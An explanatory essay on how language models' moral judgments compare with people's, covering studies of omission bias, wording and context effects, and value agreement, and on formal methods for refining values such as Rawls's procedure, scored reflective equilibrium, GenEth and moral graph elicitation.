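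People respond to information about disagreement. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal disputes from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum that also supplied much of the Norm Bank's material. They asked 2,159 people to judge two disputes each, showed some of them the percentages of forum users on each side, without any arguments, and asked again. People who saw the split changed their judgment or became less confident in it 15.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Those who were not already fully confident became more confident 25.9% of the time after seeing the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group. This gives some support to the worry that a program's summary of popular opinion can influence that opinion, even if it reports the disagreement accurately.

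## Do general-purpose language models judge as people do?

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give a moral verdict on almost any case without being trained on a special collection of moral judgments, as Delphi was. Its training has two main stages, and both affect its verdicts.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text that includes novels, advice columns and arguments on forums. To predict "betrayed" after "When Maya found out that her mother had read her diary, she felt", a model has to learn something about how people react to snooping. Whose reactions it learns depends on who wrote the text, and most of that text comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, as PsyPost points out.

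In the second stage, developers adjust the model using human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. It typically scores answers with the Bradley-Terry model, which has also been used to score kidney patients.

Suppose a mother asks whether she should read her daughter's diary. Answer A says yes, and answer B suggests talking to her daughter first. If raters prefer B 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score B about 1 point higher. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, so it becomes more likely to advise against reading the diary, although nobody labelled reading diaries as wrong. Some raters may have chosen B only because it sounded gentle or cautious, in which case the training also rewards that tone.

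Language models' moral judgments can look quite human. In *A moral Turing test*, two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, reproduced the familiar difference in how people judge the switch and footbridge cases. Later studies compare models with people on many more cases and find differences that a few trolley problems would not reveal.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In their first study, the models and 285 Americans judged 22 cases. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as a household deciding whether to save water during a drought.

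In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing. They usually recommended inaction, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

In the other nine cases, the models were more altruistic than people, but here too the difference came almost entirely from cases where the altruistic option was to change nothing. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it only required carrying on as before, such as staying in an unpleasant job that helps many people.

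A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". For example, if someone is on an important call when a roommate needs help, a model might say yes to "Do you leave the call?" 30% of the time and yes to "Do you stay on the call?" 40% of the time. The model then favours leaving 30% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second, a difference due purely to the wording. Averaging the two gives 45%, a better estimate of how far the model favours leaving. A researcher who asked only the first question could not tell a lean towards inaction from a lean towards "no".

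The third study had 491 participants and used everyday disputes adapted from Reddit. The gap between wordings averaged 4.6 points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed both biases. The pretrained version showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The pretrained result is weak evidence on its own, because a model that answered at random would also show no bias. Centaur is more informative because it was also tuned to answer questions, but to match people's actual choices. This comparison covers only one family of models.

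In *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), Maier concludes that developers cannot rely on people's ratings of chatbot answers to detect such problems. One reason may be that a rater sees a question in only one wording. "No" can be a sensible reply to either question about the call, so the inconsistency appears only when someone compares the two replies.

The lean towards "no" is hard to justify. The case against omission bias is less clear, because many people believe on reflection that causing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that anyone who removes a bias from a model must first decide which biases it should have, which is itself an ethical decision. The target is simpler for a descriptive model, which should lean towards inaction exactly as much as people do. These four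 models leaned further.

### How much the context changes a verdict

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", though the labels should make no difference. They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

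Other changes ought to matter, or at least do matter to people. Someone who would never smuggle medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas, each a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The researchers used GPT-4o to write variations that spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims close to the person deciding, for example by changing "hostages" to "your family".

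Each model answered each version 60 times, with three forms of question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination, to average out the effects of wording. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers about hostages and 21 of 60 about family, the shift is 35% − 25% = 10 percentage points.

Nearly every model shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that usually kept the rules in the basic cases shifted about as much as those that often broke them. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be less sensitive to context than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models tended to be more sensitive.

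Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Close relationships shifted people's answers most, by 12.2 points, followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and stated benefits (8.3). On average, the models showed the opposite order, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, was among the exceptions. The survey was small and the human figures are close together, so their order is uncertain.

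A model could agree with people on the basic dilemmas without responding to the same details. GPT-4o Mini matched the survey on 65% of the basic dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched it on only 35%, but its judgments shifted more like people's when a variation added benefits or suffering. With only 20 dilemmas, though, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, and most of the correlations reported for individual models are below that level.

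Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context by adjusting its internal activity as it produced an answer. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. A developer who followed this advice would be choosing how much family ties should count, but the survey measured only how much they count for its participants.

### Do models disagree as much as people do?

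*Who Gets the Kidney?* compares models with people on 14 pairs of kidney patients who differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. The models were from 2024 and early 2025. Each model went through the pairs 60 times, giving 840 answers.

When patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched people less well on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, chose patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but disagreed with people when age and drinking differed too. So a model can agree with people on each feature separately and still weigh the features differently.

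The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most varied model, and 0.24% (two of 840 answers) for Llama 3.3. When the researchers added a coin flip as a third option, the models rarely took it. Further training on a small set of human decisions made the models agree with people and express indecision more often, but *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that it did not fully reproduce people's uncertainty.

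This comparison is between repeated answers from one model and single answers from many people. One person asked repeatedly would also vary less than a crowd, since people usually give the same answer when they see the same pair of kidney patients again. Llama 3.3 may therefore resemble one person with very firm opinions. That becomes a problem if many hospitals consult the same model, because its advice would almost never include views held by a minority of their doctors.

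Some experiments also require the model to choose. When ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet replied that it had no moral preferences, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a standard follow-up that told the model to pick one of the options.

Consulting several companies' models might not help much. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested five American and five Chinese models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses that each expressed one of ten values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. They then counted how often each model chose each value. The results were almost identical across models, with correlations of 0.99 or more for every pair. Among 47 Americans, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

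The models' profile also correlated at 0.99 with the average for the 47 people, so the models resembled the average person much more than many people resembled each other. Some of the variation among people is probably sampling error, because each person answered about 107 questions and most models answered 15,000. The agreement may also partly reflect the answer options, which GPT-4o and another model wrote. If the benevolent option was usually the most sensible one, people and models would both tend to choose it whatever their values.

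### Stated values, predictions and choices

Huang and colleagues also gave the people and models a standard questionnaire, which asks how much the respondent resembles people who hold various values. These stated values predicted choices in the Reddit cases poorly, with a correlation of 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. Each profile has only ten values, so these figures are imprecise, but they give little reason to trust a questionnaire to predict how a model will answer particular cases.

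In another test, four models had to pick the response that best expressed a given value, and they were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when the instructions told them to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, averaging 3.9 points.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions about witnessing a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative: Is it right to report it? Do people report it? Do you report it? The researchers also varied the severity and type of crime, producing 1,296 prompts, and gave them to six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

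The models nearly always answered that reporting is right, and the median share of yes answers was above 90% for each model. They predicted much less often that people do report, and less often still as the relationship became closer. For example, o3-mini, an OpenAI model, answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary but that people do not do so, because loyalty may override the impulse to report. When the question was "Do you report it?", the models' answers were much closer to their judgments of what is right than to their predictions about people.

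The three answers are compatible, although the researchers call them inconsistent. A woman can believe that she ought to report her brother, expect that most people would protect their brothers, and report him anyway. The results are more useful as a warning about method. A psychologist who wants a model to stand in for human participants should not ask it what "you" would do, because the answer will probably describe someone much more willing to report a relative than the model predicts people would be.

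These predictions may also be wrong, since only four people checked a sample of 80 scenarios. No model in the study actually reported anyone. The models only gave answers about what they would do, and a model may act differently when it controls an email account.

### Noticing what matters

In the earlier example, the passenger on the bus who thinks "that's wrong" notices the man's crutches without anyone pointing them out. In a test scenario, the writer has usually selected the relevant details already. A model that reads "a teenager shoves a man on crutches to take the last seat" doesn't have to pick those details out from among the advertisements, the weather and the other passengers.

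Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this makes models look better than they are. They gave 12 published scenarios to six models and to people without training in philosophy. Each model and person had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment and say what further information would help. A separate group of 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being asked to settle the cases themselves. A second experiment used 12 new scenarios that had less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details. Another 586 people compared the answers.

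They analysed the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, whose results can be converted into the chance that an assessor would prefer a model's list of relevant features to a non-expert's. "Even" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Even |
| o1 | 56% | Even |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
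| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Even | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | Even | Even |

No model did worse than the non-experts on any of the five tasks in the first experiment. In the second, three models did worse at identifying relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. No model clearly differed from the non-experts at explaining why features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

This pattern suggests that identifying a moral feature and judging it are separate abilities. If a model identifies the important fact in 60% of cases and judges correctly in 95% of those, it will reach a well-founded verdict in 57% of all cases (0.6 × 0.95), but it would score 95% on a test that points out the fact. The two abilities can also fail in different ways. The distractors added to Norm Bank scenarios changed some models' verdicts, whereas here models overlooked relevant facts or listed the wrong ones.

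The experiment does not prove that burying the facts caused the drop. The published scenarios may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones were not, so the models could have relied partly on memory for their earlier success. The assessors were also different people, mostly from Britain instead of North America. Kilov and colleagues compared the models with the best of several human answers to each scenario, which is a harder standard than a typical person's answer. Professional philosophers did no better than the non-experts on the new scenarios, which may mean that philosophical training does not help with this task or that the assessors could not recognise when it did. A better test would use the same new scenarios with and without the irrelevant details.

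All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may detect more. The distinction still matters for any model of moral intuition, because a program that receives only the facts someone has already judged relevant reproduces only the last part of what happened on the bus.

### Matching verdicts and having good reasons

Most tests cover only that last part. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, March 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral abilities. All three researchers also worked on the experiment with buried facts, so their classification reflects the same concerns.

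| What the paper did | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Tested verdicts | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for justifications | 33 |
| Tested whether models weigh the relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether models recognise that they need more information | 3 |

By their assessment, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract the morally relevant details.

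Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to explain the problem with judging models by their verdicts. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so it would be a bad calculator despite being a good model of people. The comparison is less exact for ethics, which often has no agreed answer to check against, but it shows why matching people's verdicts cannot establish that a model reasons well.

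Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others (*Nature*, 2026) distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle to testing for competence is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. For example, a chatbot trained on thousands of discussions of the trolley cases can repeat the standard arguments about them.

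Their roadmap proposes tests that a model would be less likely to pass by imitation. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the co-author Joshua May, researchers should write cases that are new to the models and designed to elicit the wrong answer, and should vary relevant and irrelevant details together. Suppose a man lies to his wife about where he was. The verdict should change if he was arranging her surprise party, but not if it happened on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. A model that changes its verdict for both details is too sensitive, and one that changes it for neither may be reacting only to the word "lies". May does not think current systems are competent in this sense, though he thinks future ones might be.

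*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning itself. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require an answer to mention a particular person's interests, or penalise it for recommending something illegal. Another language model checks which criteria a model's written reasoning meets. The figures below are the percentages of criteria that four models from 2025 met.

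| Model | Identifying what matters | Weighing it logically | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |

All four did much better at avoiding harmful advice than at showing how conflicting considerations relate to each other. In a case about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on the tutor with the risk that they would play worse in an upcoming tournament. Avoiding harmful advice may be easier because an answer can do it by leaving something out. Scores on well-known tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning did not predict scores on *MoReBench*.

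The scoring seems to separate reasons from verdicts. Experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios, and the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. An answer can therefore omit many of the listed criteria and still be good by an expert's standards, so a middling score for a model does not necessarily indicate poor reasoning.

The length of a model's written reasoning also affects the results. In several families of models, a smaller model outscored the largest one, perhaps because it wrote out more of its steps. For models such as GPT-5, the developers could usually see only a summary of the reasoning.

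Even a complete record would not show that the reasons a model writes down produced its verdict. In Haidt's story of the siblings, the details ruled out the reasons people gave for their verdicts, and a researcher can test a model's reasons in a similar way. If the model writes that a man may break into a pharmacy because his daughter needs insulin, the researcher can remove the daughter from the story and see whether the verdict changes.

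## How is a starting set of values refined?

When someone's verdict on the pharmacy break-in does not fit her reasons for it, she can change either one. She may decide that the verdict was wrong, or that she had misunderstood what mattered to her. Delphi and the kidney models reproduce people's judgments without this kind of revision. Some researchers instead take a starting set of judgments, cases or statements and try to improve it. Several build on a method John Rawls developed.

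### Rawls's decision procedure

Rawls described an early version in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests and proposed to find one by studying the decisions of people who judge well.

Rawls starts by choosing the judges. A competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows the facts of the case. He looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for his own biases, and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. Whether he qualifies does not depend on the conclusions he reaches. Rawls later tests principles against what competent judges decide, and the test would be circular if people had to accept those principles to qualify as judges.

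He then keeps only what he calls considered judgments, which meet seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for the decision.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind.
4. The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to speak.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. Competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.
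7. The judge does not reach the verdict by consciously applying ethical principles.

Much of the data behind computational models would fail these conditions. The third excludes all hypothetical cases, including the trolley problems and the Moral Machine's crashes. The sixth excludes the kidney pairs on which people disagreed or kept changing their answers. The seventh resembles the definition of a moral intuition, except that Rawls lets the judge think about the facts for as long as he likes.

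The next step is to find an explication, a set of principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts, case by case. An explication does not have to describe what caused the verdicts, so it is not a psychological theory.

Matching the verdicts is one reason to accept a set of principles, and Rawls adds three more. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion. The principles should settle cases that had puzzled people. And when a principle conflicts with a judgment, people should sometimes decide that the judgment was the mistake. For example, people often condemn someone for a character trait he could not have changed by choosing to. Many withdraw the judgment when they notice that it breaks a rule they accept against blaming people for such traits. Rawls prefers that a factual error or a bias explain the rejected judgment, but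 he does not require it.

### Reflective equilibrium and computational ethics

Rawls later made this two-way correction the centre of his method. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when her judgments about cases and her general principles fit together after she has adjusted both. In the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight distinguishes two forms. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she finds principles that match her initial judgments and corrects a few irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and any of her initial judgments may change.

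In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a method of refining values that combines designing algorithms with studying human judgment. Their inspiration is David Marr, who described human vision in terms precise enough to program. Researchers would write down ethical principles and people's intuitions in a form a computer can use, build an algorithm from them, examine its effects and then revise the principles.

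One of their examples is an algorithm that matches donated kidneys with patients. The designers first maximise the number of transplants, but several sets of matches reach the maximum, so they need another principle to choose between them. Suppose they give priority to patients in better general health, then find that the algorithm disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses. They change the principle and test again, repeating this until the principles agree with the intuitions of a representative group of people.

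The example does not settle whether to revise the principle or the intuition when the two conflict. A program would need a rule for deciding.

### Scoring a set of beliefs

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supply such a rule. Their simulated person draws on a fixed list of sentences. She holds some of them as judgments and picks a consistent set of them as her theory. The model scores the combination on three measures, with these weights in the main examples:

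*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Each measure equals 1 − *x*², where *x* is a kind of error:

- **Account** is how well the theory matches her current judgments. She gets 1 penalty point for each judgment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. *x* is the total divided by the number of sentences on the list.
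- **Systematicity** is how much the theory explains with few principles. *x* is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory settles.
- **Faithfulness** is how many of her starting judgments survive. *x* is the number she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences on the list.

Beisbart and colleagues use seven abstract sentences linked by logical implications. The table below gives these sentences invented everyday content. A dash means the rule does not settle the matter.

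| Sentence | Truth rule | Kindness rule | Nadia's starting view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer questions truthfully (truth rule) | Yes | No | – |
| Always spare your friends' feelings (kindness rule) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the tax inspector your real income when she asks | Yes | – | Yes |
| Tell a friend who asks that his novel is dull | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tell a friend who asks that you enjoyed her party, as you did | Yes | Yes | Yes |
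| Tell a friend who asks that you like his awful haircut | No | Yes | – |
| Keep quiet about a friend's divorce at dinner | – | Yes | – |

Nadia's views conflict, because she cannot always spare her friends' feelings and also tell one of them that his novel is dull.

She first looks for the best theory while keeping her judgments fixed. The truth rule contradicts one of her judgments and has two consequences on which she has no view, so its penalty is 1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. Account is 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.948. Systematicity is 1 because the theory has a single principle, and faithfulness is 1 because she has not changed any judgments yet. The score is 0.35 × 0.948 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.982. The kindness rule has a penalty of 2.9 and scores only 0.940. No other theory scores higher than the truth rule, so she adopts it.

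She then keeps the theory fixed and adjusts her judgments. She gives up the kindness rule and accepts everything that follows from the truth rule, which raises account to 1. Faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/7)² = 0.980 because she has reversed one starting judgment, but the score rises to 0.998. Repeating the two steps changes nothing, so she stops. She has resolved the conflict, and she now also thinks she should not praise the haircut.

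The model can revise judgments even when they do not conflict. Suppose Nadia had instead started with the last five judgments in the table. She would be honest with the tax inspector and about the novel, kind about the haircut and the party, and discreet about the divorce. Many people hold a mixture like this. The truth rule and the kindness rule would then lead to equally good endings, and the model would pick between them at random.

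If it picks the kindness rule, Nadia changes her mind about the novel and no longer has a view on the tax inspector. This outcome scores 0.992, while keeping her view on the inspector as a second principle would score only 0.987. The one-principle outcome scores higher whenever systematicity has more than three times the weight of faithfulness. Nadia loses a sensible judgment about taxes because of a general preference for simple theories.

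Beisbart and colleagues recognise that the choice of weights is an open question. They point out that a critic who calls reflective equilibrium too conservative is really objecting to a high weight on faithfulness.

### Learning a principle from cases

In Nadia's example, someone has to write the whole list of sentences in advance. GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, adds to its vocabulary as it goes. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) starts from cases in which ethicists agree on the right act and on the features that make it right. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

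An earlier paper, *GENETH*, works through the example of a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the system can notify an overseer or leave the patient alone. An ethicist enters the cases one at a time:

1. The patient will come to harm without the medicine. The right act is to notify. The program asks what makes it right, and the ethicist names harm.
2. The medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable. The right act is not to notify. The ethicist names benefit, but that counts in favour of notifying, so the program asks for another feature. The ethicist adds respect for the patient's autonomy.
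3. The medicine would remove debilitating symptoms. The right act is to notify. This contradicts the second case, because both involve a benefit and a refusal and the program has given them the same numbers. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit.

The program rates how far each act satisfies or violates each duty, then subtracts the ratings for not notifying from those for notifying.

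| Case | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| Small benefit | 0 | 2 | −2 | Do not notify |
| Large benefit | 0 | 4 | −2 | Notify |

To learn a principle, the system starts with thresholds so low that either act would pass as the better one. It raises them until the wrong acts fail. If a right act fails too, it adds an alternative condition. For these three cases, the resulting principle amounts to notifying if the difference is at least 1 on preventing harm or at least 3 on benefit.

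In a fourth case, the medicine again offers a small benefit, but the patient does not respond. The right act is to notify, which contradicts the second case. This time the ethicist adds a feature for whether the patient is interacting with the system.

The program also lets the ethicist change a verdict. But an ethicist who can always add another feature never has to change one, and could protect a prejudice by finding some difference between the cases. Rawls's last test challenges judgments more, because it asks people to consider whether the principle is right and the verdict wrong.

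Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions each. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from. One of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time; the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. A majority sided with the program on every question, which is encouraging, but the researchers expected agreement on these cases.

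The same technique can start from public opinion. Awad, Anderson and colleagues use it in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (2020) to extract a rule from answers to the Moral Machine. They argue that expert committees often avoid the hardest trade-offs. Under Germany's guidelines for automated vehicles, for example, software cannot always save the driver but also cannot put the driver last. The public does give an answer when surveyed, though Awad and colleagues acknowledge that public opinion may be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may impose its interests on a minority.

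### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask the public to supply the values and also to judge which ones improve on others. Their process, moral graph elicitation, has five steps:

1. **Scenario.** The participant picks a question that someone might ask a chatbot. In the study, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
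2. **Conversation.** A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what the participant would pay attention to in answering. If the participant replies with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it may ask what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when the participant acted on that value.
3. **Values card.** The program summarises the answers on a card with a title and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit. The card leaves out purely practical considerations. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want one that is open and one that is intimate, but only the wish for intimacy would go on the card. The program later merges cards that express the same value.
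4. **Votes.** GPT-4 writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser. Here, a new value is wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one.
5. **Ranking.** If most voters agree, the program draws an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The values and arrows form the moral graph. PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links between them, then ranks the values in each context.

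PageRank gives a value more credit for improving on a value that improves on others. Suppose one participant thinks that explaining the point of homework is wiser than demanding obedience, and another thinks that finding out why the boy avoids it is wiser than explaining. Each judgment is an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, so explaining and finding out receive one arrow each. In a common version of PageRank, each value starts with 0.15 and receives 0.85 times the score of any value whose only arrow points to it. Demanding obedience scores 0.15, explaining scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28, and finding out scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.39. Finding out ranks first, although nobody compared it with demanding obedience.

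Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, in which following the arrows to wiser values leads back to the start. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair.

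The researchers also wanted to know whether values held by people with relevant experience would rank higher. In the abortion scenario, they found 60 conversations in which a participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests that the process can recognise expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance. But the result concerns one value in one scenario, and only 22% of the 60 conversations expressed that value.

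The votes are harder to trust than the cards. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by having GPT-4 also write a story for the reverse of each change. If people called both changes wise, we would learn little about the values from the arrows.

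### Starting from statements, cases or generated values

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic carried out in 2023, starts from seed statements about how an AI system should behave. Members of the public vote on the statements and add their own, and the process selects those with support across groups that otherwise disagree. Developers then use the selected statements to train a model. Voting is quick and easy to understand, but it favours statements vague enough for everyone to accept. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the results included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing".

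The researchers who developed moral graph elicitation ran two similar votes for comparison. They report that participants rated moral graph elicitation higher on every relevant question, including how much they trusted the process. But the researchers were testing a rival to their own method, and participants rated the process, not the behaviour of a model trained on the results.

Case repositories start from seed cases, such as legal questions that people might ask a chatbot. Experts identify the details that matter, a language model varies those details to produce new cases, and members of the public judge the results. A case gives more specific guidance than a statement such as "be helpful", but this method, like GenEth, requires somebody to decide who counts as an expert.

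Value Kaleidoscope starts from values that GPT-4 generates. For a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, GPT-4 lists the values, rights and duties that might apply to it, including honesty and friendship. This covers far more situations than interviews could. People can check the lists, but they will notice a bad entry more easily than a missing one.

A researcher can also do without a list of values. In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) have people play a role-playing game, then use a language model to write a moral profile of each player from their choices and justifications. But the researchers still choose the game's situations, and a player who never faces a conflict between loyalty and honesty cannot show how she would resolve it.

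In moral graph elicitation, participants supplied the values, but the researchers chose the three questions, and GPT-4 chose which values to compare. The graph can have an arrow between two values only if GPT-4 wrote a story connecting them.

### How much depends on the starting point?

The clearest tests come from simulations. Beisbart and colleagues ran their seven-sentence example from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs, the process ended in a state with the highest possible score for that starting point. This shows that adjusting the theory and the judgments in turn rarely gets stuck at a lower score. People with different starting points may still end up in different places, because faithfulness to the starting judgments is part of the score.

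A single starting judgment can decide which rule wins. When Nadia starts with the mixed but consistent set of judgments, the truth rule and the kindness rule tie. If she starts with only her judgment about the haircut reversed, the truth rule wins.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used simulations to test whether people with different views come to agree as they revise them. Revision increased agreement but did not lead everyone to the same result. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated a community in which everyone was certain to reach equilibrium individually. They found it surprisingly difficult for the community to settle on a small number of equilibria. The two results are compatible because people's views can become more similar without becoming identical.

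Such findings may not carry over to other settings. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tests the original model and three variants under a wide range of conditions. The results depend so much on the weights and the number of sentences that the paper draws no general conclusion about how well the variants perform.

With real people, the order of the cases may matter as well as their content. Knight cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A group using GenEth or a moral graph could test for order effects by giving two sets of participants the same cases in different orders.

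Philosophers disagree about whether it is a fault that the result depends on the starting point. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments some priority, because a set of beliefs can be made coherent by leaving out whatever does not fit. Michael DePaul allows a person to abandon most of her starting views, as someone might after being won over by Marx or Nietzsche. If two careful people still reach different equilibria, T. M. Scanlon recommends that they go back over the steps where they diverged and ask who made the better decision at each.

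### When should revision stop?

In the model by Beisbart and colleagues, revision stops when neither the theory nor the judgments change. It always stops eventually, because the number of possible combinations is finite and every change raises the score. This guarantee depends on the fixed list of sentences, so if Nadia meets a situation that is not on her list, she may have to start again.

GenEth accepts the first principle it finds that fits every case so far, and the next case may overturn it. Moral graph elicitation has no natural end, since new participants can always add values and votes. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, as wide reflective equilibrium requires, and he treated even firm convictions as provisional.

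In practice, revision has to stop when more of it no longer seems worth the effort. A reasonable test would be to add new cases or participants and see whether the conclusions change. If they do, it would be too early to train a model on them. The test would need to allow for people answering the same question differently on different days, which could make a finished set of values look unsettled.

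### Better values, or only more consistent ones?

Beisbart and colleagues prove that their process never lowers the score, which measures coherence, simplicity and closeness to the starting judgments. A higher score is progress only if these are the right things to measure. A slaveholder whose judgments all favoured slavery could get a high score by finding a simple principle that implied them.

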